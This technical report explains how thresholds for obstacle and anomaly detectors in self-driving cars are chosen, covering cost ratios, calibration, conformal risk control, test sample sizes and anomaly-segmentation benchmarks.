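If one image in 100 is an unfamiliar house number, this formula favours the looser of the two thresholds compared earlier for the anomaly detector ODIN once λ exceeds about 42. If one in 10,000 is unfamiliar, λ must exceed about 4,300. ODIN seldom missed the photographs from Tiny ImageNet even at the strict threshold, so the corresponding values for them are higher, at about 375 and 38,000. Two designers who agree on the costs and the prevalence could therefore still need different thresholds if they expect different kinds of unfamiliar object.

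### Why the probabilities have to be calibrated

The cost rule works only if about one in a hundred cases scored 0.01 is real. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) notes that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, meaning their probabilities lie too close to 0 and 1. This may do no harm at a threshold of 0.5, because a probability can be too extreme and still be on the correct side. But it causes misses at the low thresholds that suit dangerous hazards, because a real hazard's probability can be pushed below the threshold.

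If a network is overconfident in a way that squares the odds, it reports true odds of 1 to 10 as 1 to 100. A designer who applies the cost rule to its output will set a threshold that corresponds to a much smaller cost ratio than intended.

| Intended λ | Threshold on the network's output | True probability at that output | λ actually applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 9.1% | 10 |
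| 999 | 0.001 | 3.1% | 32 |

The car would ignore an object with a 3% chance of being real, although its designer wanted it to react to any object with at least a 0.1% chance. A test that weighted missed obstacles and false alarms equally would not reveal the problem.

There are two ways to repair this. The first is to recalibrate the scores, using labelled data to replace each score with the fraction of cases at that score that were real hazards, and then apply the threshold 1 / (1 + λ). The second is to keep the original scores and move the threshold to the score at which that fraction is 1 / (1 + λ). Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the first method gives the lowest expected cost that any decision based on the score alone can reach. The second does equally well if the fraction never falls as the score rises.

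Miscalibration adds cost only when the true and stated probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The extra cost per case, measured in false alarms, is then (1 + λ) times the distance from the true probability to the threshold. Suppose λ is 99, which puts the threshold at 0.01, and a group of shadowy objects gets a score of 0.004, though 3% of them are real. The detector ignores them all, and the extra cost per object is 100 × (0.03 − 0.01), or 2 false alarms. A designer who will never change λ therefore needs accurate probabilities only around the threshold. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that calibration over a wider range lets a user move the threshold correctly when the cost ratio or the prevalence changes.

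Calibration is hard to check even at a single score when that score is as low as 0.001. If a detector is well calibrated, about ten of every 10,000 cases with that score will be real hazards, but a sample of that size could easily contain six or fourteen by chance. Developers usually report the expected calibration error instead. To calculate it, they group detections by score and average the gap between the score and the share that are correct. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) found an error of at most 0.03 for YOLO detectors in every kind of weather tested. For Faster R-CNN, an older design, the error was 0.20 in clear weather and 0.28 in rain. An average gap of 0.03 is good by the usual standards, but it is 30 times as large as a threshold of 0.001, so it gives little assurance about decisions made at that threshold.

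According to the survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), detectors can become overconfident or underconfident when new conditions change the images, and by different amounts for different classes and sizes of object. The usual corrections need labelled examples from the new conditions, which a car entering fog doesn't have. For an object unlike anything in the labelled data, there is no sample in which to count how often detections with that score were real.

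Even a perfectly calibrated score can lead to wrong decisions when different kinds of cases share the same score. Suppose a detector gives a group of cases a 2% probability of being real, and 2% of them are. Half are shadows, which are never real, and half look like partly hidden pedestrians, of which 4% are real. With λ = 30, the threshold is about 3.2%, so the detector ignores the whole group, including the half it ought to report. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this kind of error grouping loss. No threshold on the score can remove it, because the detector needs more information to tell the two halves apart.

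### More than two classes

Most networks for driving choose among many classes, and mistaking a pedestrian for road is far more dangerous than mistaking a tree for a building. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, use a cost matrix, a table with a cost for every pair of predicted class and true class. For each pixel, their rule weights the costs of each possible prediction by the probabilities of the true classes, adds them up, and picks the prediction with the lowest total.

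Suppose the network gives a pixel a probability of 0.90 for road, 0.07 for person and 0.03 for building. If every mistake costs 1, predicting road has an expected cost of 0.10 and predicting person 0.93, so the rule picks road. If predicting road or building where there is a person costs 100, the expected cost of road rises to 7.03 and that of person stays at 0.93, so the rule picks person despite its probability of only 0.07.

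If every error has the same cost, set to 1, the expected cost of predicting a class is one minus its probability, so the most probable class has the lowest expected cost. Nearly all segmentation networks pick the most probable class by default, which amounts to giving a missed pedestrian the same cost as a detection of one who isn't there.

Another standard choice is the maximum-likelihood rule, which picks the class that would best explain the pixel, regardless of how common that class is, by dividing each class's probability by its frequency in the data. Rottmann and colleagues show that this amounts to making the cost of overlooking a class inversely proportional to its frequency. With two classes, the implied λ is (1 − π) / π, so if one case in 10,000 is a hazard, a miss is given the same weight as 9,999 false alarms. This favours rare hazards, but the weight is based on pixel counts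 rather than harm. Overlooking a pedestrian on a quiet road, where few people walk, would be given a higher cost than overlooking the same pedestrian in a busy street.

In their tests, the rule left far fewer people entirely undetected but reduced precision. They calculated the frequencies separately for each position in the image, so the implied cost of missing a person depends on where that person appears. Rottmann and colleagues present the rule as a way to avoid the ethical difficulty of writing down explicit costs. Chan and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, reject this view in a paper from the same year. A rule that looks mathematically natural still contains a cost matrix, and choosing it still affects people on the road.

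### What the costs did to one network

Chan and colleagues tested the effect using DeepLabv3+, then among the best segmentation networks, and Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes. They changed only the costs applied to the network's output, without retraining it, so any difference in the results came from the decision rule.

Besides equal costs, they drew up two cost matrices with entries mostly from 1 to 1,000. The "altruistic" matrix gave priority to everyone in traffic, especially pedestrians. The "egoistic" one was based only on the safety and comfort of the car's passenger. They describe both as improvised illustrations. The results below are for pixels in the part of the image where the road usually is.

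| Costs | People: recall | People: precision | Buildings: recall | Buildings: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 99.81% | 41.12% | 93.65% | 22.56% |
| Equal | 94.98% | 89.87% | 94.94% | 80.99% |
| Egoistic | 70.07% | 93.88% | 99.93% | 15.15% |

The network missed 30% of the pixels that showed people under the egoistic costs, 5% under equal costs and 0.2% under altruistic costs. With the egoistic costs, it missed 45% of these pixels in areas where the pavement usually is, but it found almost every building pixel, presumably because hitting a wall would hurt the passenger.

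Recall and precision together show how many false pixels come with the extra recall. Out of 10,000 pixels that show people, the network finds 9,498 with equal costs and wrongly marks about 1,071 others as people. With altruistic costs, it finds 9,981 and wrongly marks about 14,292. The change avoids 483 misses but adds roughly 13,200 false pixels, or about 27 for each miss avoided (calculated from the published rates). Going from egoistic to equal costs added far fewer, about one false pixel for every four misses avoided, because the network already gave the recovered pixels a fairly high probability of showing people and the egoistic costs had excluded them.

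Accepting an average of 27 false pixels for each miss avoided may be worthwhile if λ is 1,000 but not if λ is 10. But pixel counts are a weak guide to danger. With its default rule, the network mostly missed small parts of people half hidden behind cars or corners, so recovering many of those pixels would not have changed whether the car detected the person. False pixels also don't translate directly into false braking, since many may only widen the outline of a real person. The network dates from 2018, and a better one would add fewer false pixels for each miss avoided. Even with newer networks, though, the same output can support very different decisions about who is detected.

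### A detector with an adjustable cost ratio

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, preprint, November 2026) lets the user choose λ, the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed object. The system runs an unmodified YOLOv8x, a ready-made detector that draws boxes around objects, and then uses one of two methods to select which boxes to keep.

The simpler method uses a single threshold for all boxes. It counts the misses and false alarms at every possible threshold on 21,831 labelled driving images from the BDD100K dataset, then stores the threshold with the lowest total of λ × misses + false alarms. Because the method uses these counts directly, it doesn't need calibrated scores, but it does need new images to resemble the labelled ones.

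The other method estimates a separate probability for each box and keeps the box if that probability is at least 1 / (1 + λ). At λ = 10, it keeps boxes with a probability of 9.1% or more. A second model estimates the probability from 68 measurements, including the detector's score, the size and position of the box, how crowded that part of the image is, and the detector's own internal outputs. This can reduce grouping loss because two boxes with the same score can receive different probabilities. Including the internal outputs lowered the total cost by only about 3% compared with a model without them.

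On held-out BDD100K images, the expected calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points. On images of real fog from another dataset, the estimates were much too low. Among boxes with an estimated probability near 9.1%, 17% were real. A user who asked for λ = 10 would therefore get a ratio of about 5 in fog (0.83 / 0.17), and the system would discard boxes the user wanted to keep.

So far, the preprint supports the method's design better than its benefit on the road, because Taylor and colleagues have not yet reported their main test, which compares the total cost of the per-box method with that of a single threshold across weather conditions. They also plan to test whether recalibrating for each condition corrects the probabilities in fog, and to add a limit on misses that would raise λ whenever the user's choice left too many objects unreported.

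Two limits will remain whatever those tests show. Even at the lowest score the system accepts, YOLOv8x misses between 11% and 18% of the objects, and changing λ can't recover them because there is no box to accept. The cost formula also counts every missed object equally, so missing a distant parked car counts as much as missing a child in front of the bumper. A cost matrix could assign them different costs, but someone would have to choose the values.

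### Who should set the ratio

Some people object to choosing any number for λ, because doing so appears to put a value on an injury. Some ethical traditions rule out weighing lives against each other, let alone against a passenger's comfort. Chan and colleagues cite the ethics commission on automated driving set up by Germany's transport ministry, which gave the protection of individuals precedence over all other utilitarian considerations. They suggest that a strict reading of this could mean a network must never classify a person as anything else.

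A working detector cannot assign an unlimited cost to missing a person. That would push the threshold to zero, so the network would label every pixel as a person and the car could not move. Any threshold above zero creates some risk of missing someone in exchange for fewer false alarms.

Chan and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that people who refuse to state a cost ratio still set one. A threshold t on a calibrated probability implies that a miss is λ = (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false alarm. The software that supplies YOLOv8x keeps boxes with a score of 0.25 or more by default. If those scores were calibrated, this threshold would treat a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm. Researchers who tune a detector for the best F1 score, an average of precision and recall, also set a ratio, which Taylor and colleagues estimate at about 1.8 for their system. Few people would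 defend treating a missed pedestrian as 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm, and researchers who optimise F1 probably don't intend to.

This reply convincingly shows that λ has a value, but it doesn't help find the right one, and Chan and colleagues decline to recommend any. They note that asking the public would give different answers in different cultures. The objection is also weaker if false alarms are dangerous too. If needless braking can injure the people in the car behind, λ compares injuries with injuries rather than with comfort, which most people find less troubling. But the public record lacks the data for such a comparison.

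The manufacturer shouldn't make the choice alone, because the two errors harm different people. Misses harm pedestrians most, while false alarms harm passengers, who are often the car's buyers, and following drivers. The egoistic matrix shows how far a manufacturer could shift a detector's threshold if it considered only the buyers' interests. A regulator or the public can't correct this unless the manufacturer discloses the ratio, or at least the threshold together with evidence of calibration.

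People don't need to agree on an exact value of λ, the cost of a missed obstacle divided by the cost of a false alarm. An object with probability p of being real has a break-even ratio of (1 − p) / p. If p is 5%, that ratio is 19, so everyone who sets λ at 19 or more would report the object. People who disagree about whether λ should be 100 or 1,000 would make different decisions only for objects with probabilities between roughly 0.1% and 1%. A manufacturer could count the cases in that range and examine what happens in them, which is easier than putting a price on an injury.

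Other researchers avoid costs by setting an error budget, a limit on how often one kind of error may happen. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues, 2024) states the same total cost but does not use it, because the two unit costs differ between applications and are hard to define. Instead, the user limits one error to a fixed share, such as 1% for undetected objects in driving, and the method reduces the other error as far as that limit allows. Such a limit is easier for a regulator to state and for a tester to check than a ratio of harms. In this method, however, the limit covers only correct detections that a filter discards, not objects that the detector never found.

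A limit on the miss rate still implies a weight for misses relative to false alarms. Suppose that on a clear day, keeping misses down to 1% takes 5 false alarms per extra object found, and in fog it takes 500 (invented figures). The limit then implies that a miss is as bad as at least 5 false alarms on a clear day and at least 500 in fog, although the harm to a pedestrian is much the same in both. A fixed λ keeps the weight constant but puts no limit on how far the miss rate rises in fog. It is the more consistent choice when the harms are fairly well known. For cars they aren't, so a limit on misses is easier to defend, provided that its users also publish the number of false alarms it takes to meet it. Some methods can guarantee such a limit, but only under conditions that bad weather can break.

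## Choosing a threshold from a limit on missed objects

Instead of deciding how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, a designer can limit misses to, say, 5% of the objects in view. The best threshold is then the one that gives the fewest false alarms within that limit. Statistical methods can guarantee the limit even when a detector's scores are poorly calibrated, as long as some threshold meets it. But the guarantee usually holds only on average, and it applies only to images like those the designer used to set the threshold.

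### Fixing one error and minimising the other

Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who proved in 1933 which decision rule is best under such a limit. Like the cost rule, their rule reports a hazard when the likelihood ratio reaches a threshold. It uses the highest threshold that keeps misses within the limit, so it doesn't need the cost ratio λ or the prevalence, which determine the threshold in the cost rule.

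*Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example with two classes whose scores follow overlapping bell curves. If the class whose errors need limiting represents hazards, the Neyman-Pearson threshold misses 5% of them however common they are. When hazards are half as common as harmless cases, the threshold that minimizes total errors misses 25.7% of hazards but raises false alarms on about 9% of harmless cases, compared with 36% for the Neyman-Pearson threshold (false alarm rates calculated from the published thresholds). If only one case in 10,000 were a hazard, the threshold that minimizes total errors would miss more than 99.9% of hazards.

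Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues likewise use their error budget to read the threshold off the ROC curve. The budget limits one type of error, so any improvement in the score then reduces the other. Combining the detector's uncertainties about an object's class and position raised the share of failures recognised by 36% to 60% over conventional methods.

In practice nobody knows the exact distribution of scores, so the designer has to estimate the threshold from a sample. If the designer picks a threshold that misses 10 of 200 sampled hazards, or 5%, the true miss rate will exceed 5% more than half the time, because the sample differs by chance from the hazards on the road. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) describes an algorithm that adds a safety margin to keep the true rate within the limit with a chosen probability. For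 95% confidence that the true rate is within 5%, the threshold could miss at most 4 of the 200.

### Setting the threshold from calibration images

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a method that needs a smaller margin because it limits the average miss rate instead. The designer collects n calibration images that played no part in training, and people label the objects in them. For each image and each possible threshold t, the loss is the share of the labelled objects that the detector misses. If an image shows four cars with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, the loss is 0.5 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.25 at a threshold of 0.3. Averaging the losses over all the images gives the mean loss, M(t). The designer then chooses the highest threshold that satisfies

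n / (n + 1) × M(t) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit. The second term stands for the next image, which nobody has seen yet, and treats it as one in which the detector misses everything.

With 99 images and a limit of 5%, the condition is 0.99 × M(t) + 0.01 ≤ 0.05, so the mean loss may be at most 4.04%. The losses of the 99 images may therefore add up to at most 4, for example four images with every object missed or eight images with half their objects missed. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 images, because with fewer the second term alone exceeds the limit. With exactly 999, the detector may not miss a single object.

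To see why this works, suppose the designer could also see the next image and its labels. The designer could then pick the highest threshold that keeps the average loss over all 100 images at or below 5%. If nothing distinguishes the next image from the rest, it is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its expected loss is also at most 5%. Since the designer can't see the next image, the formula assigns it the worst possible loss. This can't raise the threshold, and lowering the threshold can't increase the misses.

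The argument has three conditions. The calibration images and the new image must be exchangeable, meaning that all orderings of them are equally probable. The loss must never rise as the threshold falls. The loss on each image must be within the limit at the lowest threshold.

The formula is only a little stricter than it needs to be. If the images are independent and the loss doesn't tend to jump at particular thresholds, the expected loss is at least α − 2 / (n + 1), which is 3% in the example with 99 images. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the formula on a network that marks polyps, which are growths in the gut, using 1,000 calibration images and a 10% limit on missed polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the network missed 9.87% of polyp pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If those results follow a bell curve, about 45% of the divisions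 exceeded 10%, so a manufacturer that calibrates once could easily end up slightly above its limit. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (Hulsman, Comte and colleagues, 2024) notes that related methods hold the limit with high probability but produce many more detections when calibration data are scarce.

Precision can rise or fall as the threshold drops, so the formula can't limit it directly. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the formula can fail almost completely with losses that behave this way. They fix this by replacing each image's loss at a given threshold with its largest loss at that threshold or any lower one. This restores the guarantee but can make the threshold much lower. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with correcting only the average loss, which gives a smaller corrected loss, but Angelopoulos and colleagues proved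 the guarantee for that version only in the limit of very large samples. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to losses that can rise or fall and to systems with several adjustable settings.

### What the limit costs in false alarms

Taylor and colleagues applied the formula to YOLOv8x with a limit of 20% on missed objects. They used the driving dataset BDD100K and a smaller one, DAWN, which has about 1,000 real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. They compared thresholds set separately for each condition with thresholds set on other images.

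| Test images | Images used to set the threshold | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, each kind of weather | Same weather | 18.8% to 19.4% | 1.6 to 6.2 |
| DAWN, fog | All four kinds together | 25.1% | Not reported |
| BDD100K, night | Clear days | 28% to 36% | Not reported |
| BDD100K, night | Same conditions | Within the 20% limit | 43 to 117 |

In fog, the single threshold for all weather missed more objects than the limit allowed in 98% of 200 random divisions of the data, so chance doesn't explain the failure. At night, meeting the limit required accepting 43 to 117 false alarms per image, or 430 to 1,170 a second at 10 frames a second. On BDD100K's training images, YOLOv8x produces about 153 boxes per image at the lowest score the system accepts, so a threshold that lets through 117 false ones may discard very few boxes.

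Some of these false alarms are badly placed boxes around real cars, because a box counts as false if it doesn't overlap a labelled object closely enough. The 20% miss rate is also calculated over every labelled vehicle and person, near or far, so the rate for those about to be hit may be different. Even so, no car could brake for every box at such a threshold. A later stage would have to reject nearly all of the boxes, and the 20% limit doesn't cover any real objects rejected at that stage.

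Taylor and colleagues also found that using a separate threshold for each kind of weather makes little difference when the designer fixes λ. The total cost was between 0.98 and 1.03 times the total cost with one common threshold.

*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to the position and class of each object. The extended method, SeqCRC, first sets the score threshold, then widens the remaining boxes to cover the objects and gives each box a list of possible classes. The researchers calibrated it on 2,500 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset and tested it on another 2,500. At a 2% limit for the first step, the detector DETR kept 18.9 boxes per image. When they counted an image as a complete failure if it was even one box short, DETR kept 26.4.

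The 2% limit is weaker than it sounds because the first step's loss counts boxes without checking where they are. If an image shows five pedestrians and the detector keeps five boxes, the loss is zero even if all five boxes are on trees. Position matters only in the second step, which has its own limit of 5%. SeqCRC doesn't limit false alarms, and Andéol and colleagues report that adding a limit on precision generally fails.

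Taylor and colleagues reran SeqCRC with YOLOv8x and kept 11.5 boxes per image, close to the published 11.7. But in one configuration the boxes had to grow by a factor of only 1.3, compared with the published 3.9. They suspect that the published software misplaces boxes when it processes several images together, though they confirmed this in only one small run. Measured losses were near their limits in both the published results and the rerun, because the calibration had enlarged the misplaced boxes to compensate. A detector can therefore meet a conformal limit while working badly, and the fault shows up only in the number and size of its boxes.

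The study by Hulsman and colleagues is one of the few to report false alarms at a guaranteed sensitivity. They calibrated a detector of lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer, to find 90% of the nodules in each CT scan on average. Four radiologists had marked the scans and often disagreed, so the researchers repeated the test with different definitions of a real nodule. The table compares results at the calibrated threshold and at an arbitrary threshold of 0.5, averaged over 10,000 random divisions of the data.

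| Radiologists who marked the nodule | Sensitivity at 0.5 | False alarms per scan at 0.5 | Sensitivity when calibrated | False alarms per scan when calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 71.29% | 1.66 | 90.74% | 118.35 |
| At least 2 | 83.35% | 2.06 | 90.65% | 14.24 |
| At least 3 | 90.34% | 1.70 | 91.35% | 2.25 |
| All 4 | 90.60% | 2.04 | 91.43% | 2.75 |

For nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, meeting the guarantee added about half a false alarm per scan. When one radiologist's mark was enough, it added more than a hundred. Calibration then reduced the missed nodules from 0.65 to 0.21 per scan, but added about 265 false alarms for each additional nodule found (calculated from the published averages). Detectors in clinical use typically raise between one and four false alarms per scan, and Hulsman and colleagues conclude that radiologists would get no practical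 benefit from a detector that raises 118. The detector was trained only on nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, which probably made those marked by only one or two harder to find.

### What the guarantee covers

Limiting the average share of objects missed per image is different from limiting the share missed across all images. Hulsman and colleagues illustrate this with two scans. If a detector finds 9 of 10 nodules in one and 1 of 2 in the other, it has found 83% of all the nodules, but the average per scan is 70%. On the road, the share across all images gives most weight to crowded streets, while the average per image gives a lone pedestrian on an empty road as much weight as a crowd.

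Images without hazards can make the limit meaningless. In SeqCRC, an image with no labelled objects has a loss of zero. If an obstacle detector were calibrated on ordinary driving, with an obstacle in 1% of the frames, it could report nothing at all and still satisfy a 5% limit, because its mean loss would be only 1%. The calibration set should therefore contain only images with hazards, as in the lung study, where every scan had at least one nodule. This makes the 999 images needed for a 0.1% limit much harder to collect.

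Even with the right images, the guarantee doesn't apply to any particular scene. A detector could meet a 5% limit by finding everything in 95% of images and nothing in the other 5%, which might all be night scenes. Andéol and colleagues point out that the guarantee also doesn't hold for every calibration set, and that a guarantee for each image is impossible without further assumptions.

Calibrating each condition separately makes the limit apply to the average within that condition, but the car's system then has to detect which condition is present. Taylor and colleagues could not reliably identify fog from the camera image alone. Each condition also needs enough calibration images of its own. For a limit of 0.1%, the seven combinations of weather and time of day that Taylor and colleagues use for BDD100K would need 7 × 999 = 6,993 images, with no misses in any of them.

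Exchangeability is hard to achieve in driving, because weather lasts for minutes or hours and successive frames look alike. A thousand frames from one foggy drive give far less information than a thousand frames from different drives. If nearly identical frames end up in both the calibration set and the test set, the test will make the threshold look more reliable than it is. Taylor and colleagues kept such frames on the same side of each data split.

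If conditions change in a known way, the designer can give the calibration images different weights. Suppose fog appears in 10% of the calibration images but in half of the images on a winter route. Each foggy calibration image then counts 5 times (0.5 / 0.1) and each clear one 0.56 times (0.5 / 0.9). Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a weighted version of their formula keeps the guarantee, provided that fog is more frequent but looks the same as in the calibration images. The guarantee applies to the average over the whole winter route, not to its foggy half alone. Weighting also can't help with weather that is missing from the calibration set, because there are no images to weight.

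For unknown changes, the expected loss can be bounded using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two sources of images. In the simplest case, all calibration images come from one source and the new image comes independently from another. The expected loss is then at most the limit plus the distance between the two sources. If one source never contains thick fog and the other always does, the distance is 1, and the detector could miss every object without violating the bound. The measured effect of moving from day to night was smaller. With the clear-day threshold, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night against a limit of 20%, but the bound doesn't guarantee that the next change will be as mild.

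Some limits can't be met at any threshold. YOLOv8x misses 11% to 18% of objects whatever the threshold, so it can't meet a 5% limit. When no threshold satisfies the formula, the standard procedure uses the lowest one available, and a designer who doesn't check for this could believe that the limit still holds. Hulsman and colleagues avoided the problem by having their detector score a dense grid of boxes covering the lungs and counting any overlap with a nodule as a detection. An anomaly detector that scores every pixel can also meet any limit, in the worst case by flagging the whole image.

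The guarantee also depends on what the calibration images contain and how they are labelled. If lost tyres appear in the images but nobody labelled them, missing them adds nothing to the loss. If no tyres appear, the calibration gives no information about how often the detector would miss one.

### Proving a very low miss rate

A test in which the detector misses nothing doesn't prove that it never will. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is close to 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 hazards without a miss, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, and after 3,000 it could be as high as 0.1%.

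The same calculation shows how much weaker a guarantee on the average miss rate is. Suppose each of 999 calibration images contains one hazard, and the designer sets the threshold just low enough to catch them all. Conformal risk control guarantees an average miss rate of at most 0.1%. But a threshold chosen this way has a 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%, chance of missing more than 0.1% of hazards. Reducing that chance to 5% requires about three times as many images.

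| Limit on misses | Fewest images for the average guarantee | Fewest images for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

These minimums allow no misses. With one miss, the 95% upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 4,700 hazards instead of 3,000. With two misses, it takes about 6,300.

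A detector's true miss rate also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would detect all 3,000 hazards only 22% of the time. At 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, it would pass 74% of the time.

Each trial has to be a separate encounter with a hazard. Twenty frames of the same tyre are closer to one trial than to twenty, and miles driven on a clear road don't count. If a car meets one obstacle every ten hours, 3,000 encounters take 30,000 hours of driving. Testers can place obstacles on a track and collect encounters much faster, but the result applies only to the objects, light and weather they chose.

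## How well detectors find unfamiliar objects on the road

Nobody can collect every object that might end up on a road, so researchers test anomaly detectors on a few dozen kinds and hope the results carry over to others. On one of these tests, the best detectors find 95% of obstacle pixels while wrongly flagging less than 0.1% of the road. They do much worse when scored on whole objects, and the tests leave out most of what a car's camera films.

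### How a tyre becomes road

Most of the networks in these tests were trained on Cityscapes to assign each pixel to one of 19 classes. Training pushes the probability of each pixel's correct class towards 1, and no training pixel has "none of these" as its correct answer. The network therefore has to extrapolate when an image contains a lost tyre. In the training images, a dark patch surrounded by asphalt is usually a shadow or a repair, so the network may well label the tyre as road.

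Networks can also assign unfamiliar objects to other classes. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a street scene in which a leading network labelled a tiger "person" with high confidence. That mistake is less dangerous than labelling an object as road, because a car brakes for people, whereas a road label gives later stages nothing to react to.

### Doubt in the class scores

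The simplest methods look for signs that no class fits well. One is a low top probability, as in the tyre example at the start of this report. Another is high entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes:

entropy = − Σ p × ln p

The tyre pixel has probabilities of 0.45 for car, 0.40 for road and 0.15 for everything else, treated as one class, which gives an entropy of 1.01. An asphalt pixel with a probability of 0.98 for road has an entropy of 0.10. But a pixel on the edge of the kerb, split evenly between road and pavement, has an entropy of 0.69, although it shows nothing unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025), a survey of about 25 methods, describes entropy as unreliable for this reason.

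Converting scores to probabilities also discards information. The network computes a raw score for each class, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between these scores. Raw scores of 12 for road and 5 for car give road a probability of 0.999, and so do scores of 2 and −5, even though the second pair indicates a poor match to both classes. Using the highest raw score avoids this loss. Shoeb and colleagues compared it on one network with entropy, which is calculated from the probabilities. The highest raw score reached an average precision of 60% on the Lost and Found test and entropy reached 37%, but the two tied at 43% on another test.

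Including some unfamiliar objects in training helps more. Researchers cut objects out of everyday photographs, paste them into street scenes, and train the network to produce high-entropy predictions for them. This raised average precision on the same two tests to 85% and 82%, but lowered accuracy on the known classes by about two percentage points.

*LARAD* argues, however, that networks trained on pasted objects learn to detect foreign textures and then overlook familiar objects in dangerous places, such as a traffic cone in the lane. It instead copies background objects from Cityscapes onto roads in the same dataset, so that only their position is wrong. Adding 6,000 such images to the training data raised average precision from 92% to 94% on RoadAnomaly, which has only 60 images.

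### Rebuilding the expected scene

Reconstruction methods detect unfamiliar objects by comparing the original image with one that a second network generates from the first network's predicted classes alone. If the first network labels a tyre as road, the generated image shows asphalt in its place, and the difference between the two images gives the anomaly score. Some versions reconstruct only the road surface.

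These methods don't need the first network to be uncertain, so they can detect a tyre that the network confidently labelled as road. However, they also raise false alarms on ordinary detail that the generator reproduces badly, particularly complex textures. Generating an image for every frame also takes time.

### Pixels that no class claims

Mask2Former, a segmentation network from 2022, separates finding a region from naming it. It outputs a set of masks, often 100. Each mask gives every pixel a value from 0 to 1 for belonging to one region, and comes with class probabilities for that region. The method RbA, short for "rejected by all", combines them for each known class k:

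q(k) = Σ (probability of class k for a mask) × (value of that mask at the pixel)

anomaly score = − Σ tanh q(k)

The first sum runs over the masks and the second over the known classes. The tanh function leaves small values almost unchanged and maps large ones close to 1.

Suppose one mask has a road probability of 0.98 and a value of 0.97 at an asphalt pixel. Ignoring the other classes, q(road) is 0.95 and the score is −0.74. At the tyre, the same mask has a value of only 0.10 and a faint car mask adds 0.05, so the score is about −0.15. The tyre scores higher, so a threshold between the two scores separates it from the asphalt. The q values of the known classes don't have to sum to one, so all of them can be low at once. The method fails if the road mask also covers the tyre.

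PixOOD takes a different approach and needs no examples of unfamiliar objects. De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, describe its steps:

1. A general-purpose vision network turns each patch of 14 × 14 pixels into a list of numbers.
2. For each class, PixOOD computes a class score for the patch and its distance from the nearest of 1,000 typical patches of that class.
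3. A likelihood ratio compares how well this pair of values fits familiar patches of the class with how well it fits unfamiliar ones.
4. PixOOD finds the share of familiar patches whose ratio is no higher. The anomaly score is one minus the largest share for any class.

If only 0.2% of road patches have a ratio as low as the tyre's, and the shares for the other classes are smaller, the tyre scores 0.998. A threshold of 0.99 should flag at most about 1% of familiar patches if they resemble the training data. This limits false alarms, whereas conformal risk control limits misses. A frame of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels has about 10,700 patches, so 1% still allows roughly 107 false alarms per frame.

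### Checking gaps in the road against text

Vision-language models can compare part of an image with a written description. In *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, Yan and Elger (2026) use one to check gaps in the detected road area. They fill in the outline of Mask2Former's road mask and treat any hole inside it as a candidate anomaly. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, then compares each candidate with descriptions of the 19 known classes, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If no description reaches a confidence of 0.8, the candidate gets an anomaly score of 0.99.

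On 100 validation images from Fishyscapes, this raised average precision to 67%, from 17% for the method it builds on. Adding general descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road" raised it to 75%. The false-alarm rate at 95% recall fell from 36% to 11%, with or without the extra descriptions. An object at the edge of the road may leave a notch in the outline instead of a hole, and this check would presumably miss it.

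### What the tests contain

Most recent papers report results on some of the following sets.

| Test set | What the images show | Test images | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found (2016), filtered version | German streets and car parks in clear weather | 1,043 | 1,709 small obstacles of 7 kinds |
| Fishyscapes Static (2019) | Cityscapes scenes with pasted objects, some with artificial fog | 1,000 | Animals, furniture, boats, aeroplanes and others |
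| Fishyscapes Lost and Found (2019) | Relabelled frames from Lost and Found | 275 | The same kinds of small obstacle |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track (2021) | Web photographs from around the world, in clear weather and snow | 100 | 262 objects of 26 kinds, including animals and unusual vehicles |
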